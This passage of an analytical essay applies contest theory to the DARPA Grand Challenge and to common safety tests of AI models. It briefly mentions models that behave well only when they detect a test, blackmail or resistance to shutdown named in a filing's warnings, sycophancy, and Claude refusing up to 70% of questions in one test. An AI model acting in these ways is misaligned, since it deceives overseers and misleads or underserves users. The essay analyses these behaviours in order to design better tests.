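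According to a 2006 copy of Wikipedia's article on the race, a weak source, DARPA announced in October 2006 that the Urban Challenge would have no cash prizes, apparently because Congress had changed the agency's prize authority. DARPA later restored the prizes, so the effect of removing them was not fully tested. Its records of which teams withdrew after the announcement, and which joined when the money returned, would be better evidence of how much the cash mattered than anything from 2005.

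### One prize or several

In theory, a single prize draws the most effort in some contests, and several prizes do in others. The best-known result is from 2001, when the economists Benny Moldovanu and Aner Sela studied contests whose entrants know their own ability but not their rivals'. As Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir summarise it in *Designing Dynamic Contests*, one prize is best when each extra unit of effort costs the same as the last (linear costs) or less, but several may be better when each extra unit costs more (convex costs).

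A first prize mainly motivates strong entrants, while a second prize also gives middling ones something realistic to aim for. If the strong entrants are already working so hard that doing more would be very difficult, adding money to the first prize gets little extra effort from them. Putting the same money into a second prize may get more, because middling entrants can still easily do more work.

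Costs in the desert race were probably convex, because the date was fixed and volunteers had only so many free evenings. They are probably convex in AI as well, because each further gain in a model's score tends to need more computing than the one before. Moldovanu and Sela's result therefore gives some support to awarding several prizes in both cases. But they assumed that the sponsor values everyone's effort, and a sponsor who needs only one vehicle to finish has less reason to encourage mid-ranked teams.

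The number of entrants matters too. The simple model extends to several prizes if the second-prize winner is drawn from the remaining entrants, each with a chance proportional to its spending, and the third-prize winner is then drawn the same way. The next table compares a single $2 million prize with the same total split 4:2:1 among three prizes, the proportions DARPA used in 2007. The comparison uses linear costs, which favour the single prize.

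| Equal entrants | Total spending, one prize | Total spending, three prizes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.33 million | $0.62 million |
| 5 | $1.60 million | $1.29 million |
| 23 | $1.91 million | $1.86 million |

Splitting the prize among three places lowers teams' spending by less than 3% with 23 entrants, but by more than half with three, because even the last-place team then collects about $286,000. DARPA could therefore have paid three places in 2005 with almost no loss of effort, at least if the teams had been equally good. Copying the 2007 prizes in a common test with only a handful of frontier developers would reduce effort more.

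### When the task may be impossible

In these models everyone knows that someone will win, but that was not true of the desert race after 2004. If several good teams fail, the others may conclude that the task is impossible and give up.

*Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2015) examines how a sponsor should respond. The sponsor needs only one success. It can choose whether to announce successes immediately, and whether to give the whole prize to the first successful entrant or share it equally among all who succeed by the deadline. To put numbers on the paper's two-round example, suppose that two teams compete for $2 million. There is a 50% chance that the task is possible, and if it is, a team that works for a round has a 50% chance of succeeding. Each round of work costs a team $205,000.

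In a public winner-take-all contest, both teams will work in the first round, when each has an expected reward of $375,000. If both fail, they learn of each other's failure and lower their estimate of the chance that the task is possible from 50% to 20%. The expected reward for another round is then only $150,000 each, so they stop. Even a team that knew its rival had stopped would expect only $200,000.

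Now suppose that the sponsor keeps first-round results secret and shares the prize equally. A team that has failed doesn't know how its rival did:

- There is a one in six chance that the rival succeeded. In that case the task is possible, and half the prize is still available. Another round of work is worth $500,000.
- There is a five in six chance that the rival failed too, and another round is worth $150,000, as before.

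The average is about $208,000, just enough to cover the cost. Both teams keep working, and the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 37.5% to 46.9%.

The sponsor has to change both rules to get this benefit. If it keeps results secret but still pays only the first team to succeed, a team whose rival has already succeeded can no longer win any money, and the value of another round falls to $125,000. If it shares the prize but announces results, two teams that have both failed are as discouraged as under winner-take-all.

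The advantage also depends on the cost. If a round cost $100,000, both teams would keep working under either design. Halac and colleagues also find that, in their example, the public winner-take-all contest is always best when everyone knows the task is possible. In their more general model, the best design can start as a public winner-take-all contest and switch to secret results and equal shares if nobody has succeeded by a set date.

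The desert race fits this theory badly, because applications rose after the public failures of 2004. Applications may have risen because failures like Sandstorm's six-inch error looked fixable.

The model by Bimpikis and colleagues allows for partial progress. In it, news that a rival has completed the first stage encourages other competitors by showing that the stage is possible, but also discourages them by showing that someone is ahead. In March 2004 no team had a significant lead, so the encouraging effect could easily have been stronger.

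Results would be hard to keep secret in an AI contest. Halac and colleagues find that their conclusions still hold when entrants can tell each other about a success, presumably because an entrant who has to share the prize does better by keeping quiet. But an AI developer that solved a famous task would usually want its customers to know immediately. Secrecy during the contest would also deprive entrants of the feedback a leaderboard provides. This design is therefore worth considering only for tasks that may be impossible and that developers would have no commercial reason to announce solving.

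### Paying before the finish

A sponsor can also pay some of the money before the contest ends. Lemus and Marshall (2025), in *Contingent Prizes in Dynamic Contests*, studied prizes for whoever leads at a set time, or for the first entrant to reach a milestone. A $100 million contest for removing carbon dioxide from the atmosphere used such prizes, setting aside up to $15 million for 15 entrants after its first year, along with $50 million for the eventual winner and $30 million for three runners-up.

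A simplified version of their example shows a benefit and a drawback of an early prize. An entrant competing for $100,000 can make one attempt in each half of the contest. Each attempt has a 10% chance of producing a score good enough to win at the end, and a 30% chance of producing one good enough to lead at half-time.

If the sponsor pays the full $100,000 at the end, an attempt with a 10% chance of winning is worth $10,000. If the sponsor instead pays $30,000 to the half-time leader, the first attempt is worth $16,000, from a 30% chance of the $30,000 and a 10% chance of the remaining $70,000. A second attempt, after a weak first score, is then worth only $7,000. An entrant whose attempts cost $12,000 each will take part only if there is an early prize. An entrant whose attempts cost $9,000 each would make the first attempt either way, but would make a second, if it needed one, only when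 the whole prize is paid at the end.

To find out which effect is larger in practice, Lemus and Marshall simulated the 57 Kaggle contests from their leaderboard study again with different prizes. The best of the six designs they compared gave one prize to the first entrant to pass a milestone score and another to the leader at the end. In the 2023 version of the paper, they report that a well-chosen simple design would, on average, have needed 52% of the money to match the performance of a single final prize.

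Sponsors don't know in advance how hard a contest will be, so the researchers also looked for one rule that would work well across all 57. If the early prize comes exactly halfway through, the best split is 30% then and 70% at the end. If the sponsor can also choose the date, the best choice is to pay 25% about two-thirds of the way through.

They then ran an experiment in which students at two universities competed on Kaggle in groups of up to five. The researchers randomly assigned each group one of three prize rules: everything to the final leader, 30% to the leader two days before the end, or 30% to the first student to pass a milestone. The milestone prize improved results by more than the simulations had predicted. This finding is more convincing because the experiment did not depend on the model's assumptions.

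Early payments are not always better. Lemus and Marshall cite a 2021 study by Klein and Schmutzler in which theory favoured a single prize at the end of a two-stage contest, and that prize produced 41% more effort in the laboratory. The gains from early payments are likely to be largest in long, crowded contests like those on Kaggle.

In 2005 DARPA paid nothing before the finish, but its selection stages had some of the same effect as early prizes. The Gray Team got its car back from the company that fitted its computer controls in mid-March, six weeks before its site visit. Its obstacle-avoidance software first worked at three in the morning before the visit. After passing, the team threw away most of that code and started again. The site visit made the team build a working vehicle early, even though the only reward for passing was permission to continue.

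### Strong entrants, weak entrants and risk

In the simple model, every entrant spends less when another rival joins. Going from 22 to 23 entrants lowers each one's spending by about 4%, although total spending rises slightly. Real entrants differ in ability and don't all respond the same way.

Lakhani, Boudreau and Menietti, in *Performance Responses to Competition across Skill-Levels in Rank Order Tournaments*, studied 2,775 people in 755 contests to write software algorithms. Organisers assigned contestants at random, so the size of a contest did not depend on how skilled or keen its contestants were. Most contestants did worse when there were more rivals, but the most skilled did better. A plausible reason is that very good programmers can beat a weak field without much effort, and a larger field is more likely to include someone who could beat them. Average programmers may try less because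 more rivals reduce their already small chance of winning.

A big gap in ability can discourage both entrants, because the weaker one has little chance of winning and the stronger one has little need to try harder. If two entrants compete for $2 million and one gets four times as much out of each dollar, each spends $320,000 in equilibrium, compared with $500,000 if they were equally efficient.

A sponsor who cares only about the best result should welcome a large field that includes several strong entrants. A sponsor who also wants weaker entrants to improve might use separate divisions or more prizes. In AI, this could mean ranking small developers separately from the companies with the most computing power.

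Entrants who are behind can also respond by taking more risk, because under a winner-take-all rule finishing second pays no more than crashing. Suppose a team would certainly finish second if it drove carefully, but would have a 10% chance of winning and a 90% chance of crashing if it drove recklessly. With a single prize of $2 million, the reckless plan is worth $200,000 on average and the careful plan nothing. Adding a second prize of $1 million would make the careful plan worth five times as much as the reckless one.

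In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (2012), Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero found evidence of this in professional weightlifting. Lifters must announce a weight before they attempt it, so the researchers could measure the risk a lifter chose separately from the result. Athletes just behind the leaders took the most risk, and those much further back took less.

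In *Of Tournaments and Temptations* (1996), Keith Brown, Van Harlow and Laura Starks found something similar among investment managers. Funds losing at mid-year tended to increase their volatility more than funds that were winning. Later work with daily data cast doubt on that result, so the weightlifting study is the better evidence.

Such gambling is hard to see in the desert race. Teams could not adjust their vehicles after the start, so any gamble had to be planned beforehand, and DARPA's speed limits restricted how much a team could gain by driving fast. Carnegie Mellon avoided choosing between speed and caution by entering both a fast vehicle and the cautious Sandstorm, whose second place Watzman called a surprise. Only the winner received a prize in 2005, so careful driving could earn money only if every faster vehicle failed. Under the 2007 prizes, the university's second and third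 places would have earned it $1.5 million.

Because there was only one prize, a small fault could also cost a team $2 million. The Gray Team's car had what the team called its "$2 million bug", a software error that slowed it from 30 mph to 2 mph on dry lake beds. The team had missed the error because it had never tested in so wide an open space. Trepagnier told PBS that DARPA's director later said the car would otherwise have beaten Stanford or come very close. That is plausible, since driving 1.3 miles at the lower speed would account for the entire 37-minute gap.

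A trailing AI developer could also gamble by submitting an experimental version that does very well on some tasks and fails badly on others, or one tuned closely to what the developer expects the test to contain. Either could be a sensible bet if only first place counts. The organiser can discourage this by testing each model repeatedly and giving credit for places below first.

### Whether a common test needs a prize

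A single $2 million prize for the winner of the 2005 race was easy to explain and to budget for. It probably helped attract attention, which brought in sponsors and volunteers. But it can't account for most of what the teams spent, and there is little reason to think the vehicles would have been worse if DARPA had divided the money between three teams. The winner-take-all rule looks like one of the easiest features of the race to replace.

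For frontier developers, cash would matter even less. In the simple model, a sponsor who wanted five equal companies to spend $100 million each on a test would have to offer $625 million. The leading companies already spend heavily to attract customers, so a prize of a few million dollars would not change their plans. If they took part, they would do so for the result itself, or because customers or governments expected it.

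Funding for expenses could still help smaller entrants. According to NOVA, Virginia Tech's team spent more on travel and lodging for its trips to California and Nevada than on building both its vehicles. A travel grant would have helped those students immediately, while a larger first prize would have done little for them. Organizers of a common test could similarly pay for the computing that universities and small companies need to take part, much as DARPA funded some teams' development in 2007.

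Announcing a single winner would bring back the incentive to gamble, even without a cash prize, and would draw attention to a lead that might be luck. Listing every model that met a fixed standard would give more developers something to aim for, and would cost nothing extra however many passed. But a developer would have no reason to improve after passing, so the organiser should also publish the scores and raise the standard each year.

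If a place on that list is valuable, the organiser can attach conditions to it, such as requiring developers to explain their models' failures. That would work only if being left off the list hurt a company more than explaining the failures did.

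## Commercial rivalry and the cost of safety

Few of the 2005 teams sold products whose sales could suffer from a bad result in the race. A frontier AI developer entering a shared test would be selling the tested model to customers who could switch to a rival. That gives it stronger reasons to do well than DARPA's prize could, and some of those reasons work against safety.

### What a higher rank is worth

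Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public shows how much money is at stake. The company took in $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about $17 billion of it in the third quarter, according to a CNBC report quoted by Tsai (2026) in *Anthropic S-1*. The third-quarter figure works out to $2 million, the amount of DARPA's prize, about every 16 minutes.

Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Most of that was an accounting adjustment for the company's rising valuation, and its operating loss was only $693 million. But it owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, and will struggle to pay unless its revenue keeps growing or investors keep funding it.

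It isn't clear how much revenue a leaderboard place brings, but even a small gain would far exceed the 2005 prize. One per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, for example, is $170 million. In the simple contest model, five equal companies competing for that sum would each spend about $27 million. A common test could therefore attract a lot of effort without any prize.

Commercial rivalry also has no fixed end. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, studied 106 occasions between March 2024 and September 2026 on which one of 12 developers replaced its top-rated model. On average, each developer did so about every three and a half months. A two-month safety check would take up more than half of that time, so a company that skipped it could gain a real lead.

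Frequent releases also give developers more chances to come first by luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) recommends that a developer claim the lead only if its margin exceeds the amount by which luck typically inflates a top score. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) examines a way to reduce the advantage of entering many versions. Each developer ranks its own models, and if a model scores higher than one its developer ranked above it, the organiser lowers its score. This limits how much a weaker version can gain from a lucky result, but a developer may have reason to lie in its ranking. If its best model has no chance of winning overall, a truthful ranking can only hurt its second model's chances on a separate leaderboard.

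A faulty AI model can also harm people who never bought or used it, whereas a team whose vehicle broke down in 2005 bore most of the loss itself. Anthropic warns investors in its filing that its models could blackmail people, resist shutdown or create "existential risks" to society, according to a report in The Register that Tsai quotes. Companies list remote dangers in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not a forecast. But if such harms occurred, the company would bear only part of the loss and would keep the revenue from an earlier release.

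### How the race contained its dangers

DARPA allowed driverless vehicles weighing up to 20 tons to travel at up to 40 mph, so it planned for failures. It sent them through desert without ordinary traffic, started them five minutes apart to keep them from bunching up, and lowered the speed limit to 10 mph where going faster would be unsafe.

Every semi-finalist also had to fit an emergency-stop unit, a radio switch that let DARPA staff start and stop the vehicle from a safe distance. DARPA owned the units and issued them before the Speedway trials. Each vehicle went through a safety inspection and a stop test before DARPA assessed its driving. During the race, the agency tracked every vehicle, and staff in its command centre or the crew in the control vehicle following behind could order a stop if they saw danger developing.

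These measures did little to improve the vehicles' driving. Most failed, and several went off the road, but in a place and at a speed where DARPA could usually limit the damage. A tester can create similar conditions for an AI model, but doing so is much harder once the model is on sale.

| Measure in 2005 | During a test of an AI model | Once the model is on sale |
|---|---|---|
| Desert route without traffic | A separate computer system with fake accounts and data | Customers connect the model to real accounts and files |
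| Emergency-stop unit | The tester can end the run | The developer can cut off access, unless it has released the model itself |
| Control vehicle behind each entrant | A person or program checks each action | Mostly automatic monitoring by the developer |
| Starts five minutes apart | One model at a time in each system | Release to a few customers before the rest |

The most important difference is who can stop the system. A DARPA crew could stop the vehicle in front of it and had no financial stake in that vehicle. A developer that withdraws a model loses sales, and its competitors may gain them. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was about $185 million a day. Withdrawing one model would cost much less than that, since many customers could use an older one, but the company would still have a strong reason to wait for more evidence before doing so.

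Withdrawing a model may also require several companies to act. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Anthropic's models, as Rijo notes, so a withdrawal has to reach their customers too. If a developer has released a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall every copy.

The organiser of a common test could stop a dangerous run and withdraw a score, but it couldn't stop developers from selling their systems unless they agreed to this in advance or a government gave it the power. Without either, it would lack the authority to stop an entrant that wanted to continue, which was the most useful part of DARPA's safety system.

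### Competing on several capabilities

Speed and safety compete for the same staff, computing and time. Raman and colleagues' model helps to show how a leaderboard affects that choice, although they designed it to explain why AI models become similar or different. Each developer divides its investment among several capabilities, such as coding, mathematics and science. It tries to win as many comparisons with rival models as possible while keeping its costs down. Its utility, or payoff, is

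uᵢ = [1 ÷ (N − 1)] × Σⱼ Σₖ wₖ σ(Fᵢ(xᵢ)ₖ − Fⱼ(xⱼ)ₖ) − c(Σₖ xᵢₖ),

where j runs over developer i's rivals and k over the capabilities. The symbols mean:

- N is the number of developers.
- xᵢ is developer i's investment, and xᵢₖ is the part it puts into item k.
- Fᵢ is its production function, which turns investment into capabilities. It differs between developers because they have different staff, data and methods.
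- σ turns the gap between two models into a chance of winning a comparison, with 50% for equal models.
- wₖ is the weight of capability k in the overall result. The weights add up to 1.
- c is the cost of the total investment.

In words, a developer's payoff is its average weighted chance of beating a rival, minus what it spends.

In the researchers' example, two developers specialise on a test that gives equal weight to two capabilities, such as coding and mathematics. One developer is four times as good at turning investment into coding ability, and the other has the same advantage in mathematics. Each invests one unit in its strong subject and nothing in its weak one, and wins two-thirds of the comparisons in its strong subject. Another small investment there would raise its overall win rate by 1/18 per unit, exactly what a unit costs. In its weak subject the gain would be only 1/36 per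 unit, so neither developer has a reason to change.

Users get better models, but each developer still wins half of its comparisons overall, the same share as if neither had invested. Neither can safely stop investing, because the other would then pull ahead.

The theory identifies conditions that produce similar or specialised models:

- If two developers have the same production function, there is a stable outcome in which they build models with the same strengths. Nearly identical functions produce nearly identical models, provided that small changes in a developer's situation don't cause large changes in its investment.
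- If the cost of improving each capability differs enough between developers, and keeps differing as they improve, their models end up with different capabilities. Their relative strengths also differ, unless one model is simply better overall.
- Very different developers can still build similar models if the test gives them a reason to. In one example, two developers invest in opposite things, but both end up strong in the capability that counts for 65% of the result.

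The outcome is stable only if the benefits of further investment shrink quickly enough. If a developer with a tiny lead wins almost every comparison, each developer may always have a reason to move just ahead of the other.

Raman and colleagues then looked at how models had actually developed, using LMArena's ratings for 422 models from 59 organisations in eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. They found little sign that developers were converging on one set of strengths. The average similarity between two developers' profiles was almost exactly what chance would produce. Google's and Meta's models tended to be relatively strong in creative writing, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's were better at following instructions.

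In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, these differences lasted, with the developer either above its expected level in every quarter or below it in every quarter. This is partly because a developer may have the same top model for more than one quarter. The differences also shrank later in the period.

Overall performance has converged much more clearly. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model fell by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66%. A longer list of models would by itself narrow these gaps somewhat, but the number of developers within 100 points of the leader also grew by a factor of 2.4.

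Developers improved most where they had been furthest behind. When a developer was 10 points further behind the leader in a category, its next top model typically gained an extra 4.8 points there. Random errors in the ratings can create a similar pattern, because a model whose rating is too low by chance tends to be followed by one that looks better. The researchers estimated that this effect accounts for only about 1 of the 4.8 points.

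They also examined OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to models from many developers. Models within 150 points of the LMArena leader handled 70% of the tokens (small pieces of text) that passed through the service. Usage also spread across more developers. By a standard measure of concentration, the effective number of developers in use rose to 2.7 times its January 2025 level by August 2026.

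This is good evidence that developers can compete closely without building identical models. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that leaderboards caused the convergence. Developers also copy one another's methods, hire one another's staff and buy similar computers. OpenRouter handles only part of the market, and sometimes chooses a model automatically for the customer.

### When overtaking is cheap

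Closer competition makes small improvements more valuable, including those that raise only the benchmark score. Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) study this in a simpler setting in *Leaderboard Incentives*. Each developer has a model of fixed quality and can pay for extra training aimed at one benchmark. The developer's reward depends only on its rank.

They prove that if the competition ever settles down, it ranks the models by their real quality. The trouble is that it may never settle:

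1. In a stable outcome, the weakest model is last. Its developer gains nothing from training that leaves it there, so it does none.
2. The next-weakest model would stay ahead of it without extra training, so its developer stops too. The same reasoning applies all the way up the ranking.
3. A stable outcome therefore has no benchmark-specific training at all. But if any developer can then pass the model above it for less than the higher rank is worth, it will do so, and the outcome isn't stable.

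Developers then keep spending to overtake one another, and their ranking at any moment may not match the quality of their systems. A winner-take-all reward concentrates this pressure on first place, while rewards that fall gradually from one rank to the next reduce it.

Chen and colleagues recommend that the organiser give every model the same benchmark-specific training before the test. Such training helps less the more a model has had, so a developer that has already done some in private keeps little of its advantage. They tried this with five sizes of one model on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Without the shared training, 18 extra steps were enough to change the ranking. They estimated that after 3,000 shared steps, a developer would need 384,668 more to change it.

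That estimate extends a fitted curve far beyond the 3,000 observed steps. The largest version was also 28 times the size of the smallest, a much wider gap than exists between rival companies' leading models. The direction of the effect is convincing, but its magnitude may be very different for frontier models. Developers would also have to let the organiser train their models, which some would refuse.

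In *Impacts of Aggregation on Model Diversity and Consumer Utility*, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) show that ranking models by win rate can encourage developers to build similar models, even when users would benefit from specialized ones. They propose a weighted win rate, which multiplies the chance that users choose an answer by the answer's value.

A calculation with their formulas shows the difference. In this example, an existing model gives answers worth 1 on each of two tasks. A developer can build a new model worth 2 on both tasks, or one worth 4 on the first and 0 on the second. Users usually, but not always, pick the better answer.

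| New model's value on the two tasks | Average win rate | Weighted win rate, total | Total value to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 73% | 2.92 | 3.46 |
| 4 and 0 | 61% | 3.81 | 4.59 |

A developer seeking the highest win rate would build the balanced model, which has the same profile as the existing one. Raman and colleagues' data suggest that the pressure to be alike has not been overwhelming so far. Users would get more from the specialist, and the weighted score rewards it, but that score depends on someone judging accurately how valuable an answer is, which is harder than choosing the better of two.

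### From patent races to an experiment

Economists studied how rivalry affects innovation long before anyone applied the question to AI. In models of patent races from the 1970s and 1980s, competition could speed up innovation and lead firms to act early to keep rivals out. These models mostly left out the risk that moving faster would make the product dangerous.

*Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build a powerful AI. Taking more precautions slows a team down. The fastest team wins, and the fewer precautions it took, the higher the chance of disaster. More teams and greater hostility between them can increase the danger. Better information about everyone's progress can also increase it, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can see that a small cut in safety could put it in front. A public capability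 ranking provides this kind of information.

Researchers, including The Anh Han and colleagues in 2020, later modelled how regulation and repeated competition change these incentives. Such models rely on assumptions about how people respond to a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people behaved in an experimental race.

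Participants recruited online played in pairs, each representing a company. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after each round from the fifth onwards it had a 20% chance of ending. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

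Players also earned points each round. If both chose safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If only one chose unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. But a player who had made unsafe choices and won or tied the race could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of that player's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

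The main comparison of the three risk levels covered 98, 105 and 138 participants. The next table shows how often a slightly smaller group made unsafe choices from the second round on. It also shows the average points a player would earn under three patterns of play in a nine-round race.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe choice against an always-safe rival |
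|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 56% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 56% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

The last three columns help explain why unsafe choices were so common. Even at the highest risk level, a player who makes a single unsafe choice against an entirely safe rival wins the race and adds only a 10% chance of a setback. If both players respond by choosing unsafe every time, they do far worse than if both had stayed safe.

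Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would make unsafe choices less often at 90% risk than at 60%, and that people's general willingness to take risks would affect their choices. Neither prediction held. The researchers added the 10% group later, and its higher rate of unsafe choices is hard to interpret because they ran the three groups in different months and 69% of the 10% group were from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. After adjusting for nationality and other characteristics, they found no significant difference between the risk levels.

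The main findings come from unplanned analyses. The odds of a player making an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after a rival had made one in the previous round. Another analysis, which allowed for differences between pairs, found a much weaker link, so some of the apparent response may come from pairs in which both players were inclined to take risks anyway.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose safe, being a step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and was not significant when the researchers excluded each player's first choice. But after a player had chosen unsafe, those further ahead were somewhat more likely to choose unsafe again.

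For companies, the experiment is best read as an illustration of how a race can reward risk. Every participant faced a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one. The players were individuals competing for £2, whereas companies have boards, lawyers and employees who may object. In the game, the risk-taker also bore the whole loss. Companies can pass some of the harm to outsiders, which could make them less careful than the players, though regulation and the fear of losing customers give them reasons to be careful.

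### Making safety the ranked quantity

One reply to these worries is to rank developers by safety, so that each tries to be safer than the others. Raman and colleagues' model gives this idea some support. When safety has weight in the ranking, a developer can gain by investing in it. Otherwise, the developer gains only where the same work also improves something else the ranking counts.

Safety may need a large weight in the overall result before developers invest in it. If two equally able developers face the investment cost from the earlier example and the same diminishing returns in every category, neither gains from investing in safety unless it counts for more than about 22% of the result. Each invests half a unit at a weight of one-third and 1.25 units at a weight of one-half. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why adding a minor safety category to a capability index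 might change nothing. The weight that matters is the one customers and governments apply. If buyers look only at the coding score, a separate safety ranking won't affect sales much.

Ranking safety could also make companies more secretive about it. In the model, a developer that uses a new technique to move half a point ahead of an equal rival wins that category 62% of the time, up from 50%. If it publishes the technique and the rival adopts it, the advantage disappears. A company competing for first place in safety would therefore have a reason to publish less about safety than frontier developers do now.

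A ranking may also fail to measure ability. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models contestants who can raise their scores in two ways. Creative effort, such as working out a new approach, depends on expertise. Mechanistic effort, such as trying thousands of settings, takes little expertise, and AI makes it easier. In the model, once AI is good enough, everyone relies on mechanistic effort and the scores no longer show who is able.

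Researchers tested part of this on nearly 1,500 programs from Kaggle contests held before ChatGPT's release. Stronger contestants used roughly 50% more creative techniques than weaker contestants, but about the same number of mechanistic ones. Scores in those contests still reflected ability, but the data can't show whether that remains true with today's AI.

A developer can similarly raise a model's score on a safety test in two ways. It can find out why the model helps with dangerous requests and correct the cause, or it can use AI to write thousands of requests like those in the test and train the model to refuse them. The second method may fail if someone phrases a request differently, but it costs less, so a developer under pressure to release will prefer it unless the test can distinguish between the two methods.

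| Feature of the ranking | Rewards safer models if | Rewards passing the test if |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | They are new and look like ordinary use | Developers can predict them, or the model can recognise them as a test |
| Harmless requests | Refusing them lowers the score | A model can score well by refusing almost everything |
| Failures | The most harmful ones count most | A trivial mistake counts as much as a disaster |
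| Version tested | It is the one customers use | It is a special version |
| Incidents after release | They lower the score | They have no effect |

A model that can detect that it is being tested is an especially serious problem, because it could behave well during the test and differently for customers. A vehicle in 2005 could not do well at the Speedway and then deliberately drive worse in the desert. Chen and colleagues' remedy of first training every model on safety tasks would not help, because testing the models after that training would measure how safe they could become, and customers need to know how safe they are now.

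Checks after release can make safety work cheaper than cheating. If fixing a problem costs a company $50 million and training for the test costs $1 million, cheating saves $49 million. If losing its place in the ranking would cost the company $500 million, a 10% chance of getting caught creates an expected loss of $50 million, slightly more than the saving. This deterrent works only if investigators can find the failures and the organiser is willing to act on them.

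Theoretical results conflict on how steep the rewards should be. Qiu and colleagues find that larger rewards for the top contestants bring out more creative effort, while Chen and colleagues find that a large reward for first place encourages gaming. The results differ because Chen and colleagues treat a model's quality as fixed, so extra effort can improve only its score, whereas Qiu and colleagues assume that effort can improve the work itself. For safety, steep rewards make sense only if the organiser is confident that real improvement is the main way to win.

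Even an honest safety ranking would show only which model was safest, and that model could still be dangerous. DARPA ranked vehicles by speed, but to take part, each had to pass a safety inspection and a stop test before DARPA assessed its driving. A common test for AI models could likewise require every model to meet a safety standard before it received a capability score. Developers would then lose less by sharing safety methods, because helping a rival pass would not stop them from passing too.

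A pass mark would not remove the incentive to game the test. In Chen and colleagues' model, when everyone above a cut-off gets the same reward, that incentive is strongest for those just below it. An organiser with a limited budget should therefore give more retests to models that only just passed.

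## Who runs a common test

An organiser that sets a safety standard for AI models and decides which models meet it has a lot of influence over the companies selling them. DARPA had such authority over the teams in 2005. Companies, governments and private testers each have some of that authority over frontier developers, but none has all of it.

Running a contest involves four powers:

- Setting the task: choosing the test, the scoring rule and any pass mark.
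- Admitting entrants: deciding who may take part and on what terms.
- Running the test: supplying the equipment, supervising entrants and settling disputes.
- Publishing the result: deciding what outsiders learn.

A neutral organiser holds all four and has no stake in which entrant does best.

### What DARPA controlled and what it spent

DARPA held all four powers and entered no vehicle, but it also paid for the race and belonged to a military that hoped to use the technology. While planning the contest, its senior staff consulted the head of the Marine Corps and the general in charge of Army training and doctrine, surveyed several routes, and chose the one with conditions most like those US forces faced abroad. DARPA told Congress that the contest let it compare many competing technologies directly, which was useful to military planners.

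These interests gave DARPA a reason to want some team to finish, but little reason to prefer one team to another. DARPA halted TerraMax at sunset but let it continue the next morning, because officials judged that the truck might still beat the ten-hour limit. If DARPA had owned the truck, the other teams would have had good reason to object. The agency was less neutral between countries, since every team leader had to be a US citizen.

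DARPA also protected fairness by requiring that government-funded resources be open to every team. Each team had to certify in its application that it complied. In an AI test, the equivalent resources would be government computers, sample tasks and time with the testers. A developer that has already put several models through an organiser's tests knows more about those tests than a newcomer does. The organiser could reduce that advantage by giving every entrant the same documents and the same number of practice runs.

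DARPA spent $7.8 million besides the prize, or roughly $340,000 for each vehicle that raced. The expenses included planning contractors, surveys of the route and its wildlife, a tracking network with four hilltop towers, and the lease of 30 pickup trucks to follow the vehicles. More than 200 people worked on the event in its final two weeks, with 18-hour days. The true cost was probably higher, because DARPA reused equipment from 2004 and its list of expenses doesn't include pay for the roughly 100 government employees who helped.

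An AI test needs computing, secure systems and experts to write new tasks. But a budget of $7.8 million is about what Anthropic took in every hour in the third quarter of 2026, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to a common test. Getting access to unreleased models and authority over the companies that make them is much harder.

### Rivals testing each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried doing without an organiser. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and both published their findings that August. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They reported several weaknesses:

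- GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help simulated users with harmful requests.
- Every model except o3 sometimes flattered users or agreed with them when it should not have.
- The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy. They gave few false answers as a result, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more questions and made more mistakes.
- The Claude models resisted attempts to bypass their safeguards less well than o3 did.

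Anthropic also concluded that o3 behaved at least as well overall as its own models. That finding is more credible because it went against the company's commercial interest.

The exercise showed that direct competitors can test each other and publish unflattering results. Each company chose its own tasks and had designed many of them around its own models, so it was not a common test. Both companies warned against treating the results as exact comparisons. The models were already on sale, so the findings came too late to affect their release.

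Cross-testing also depends on each company continuing to give the other access. Shortly before the reports came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing, but it could have refused that too. Fear of losing access, or of a harsher report in return, could make a tester more lenient.

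The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reports that the two companies later discussed further testing of each other's AI, before the 2026 security incidents involving OpenAI's technology. Those incidents strengthened the case for such testing, but a private deal between two companies would still leave out Google, Meta and every other developer.

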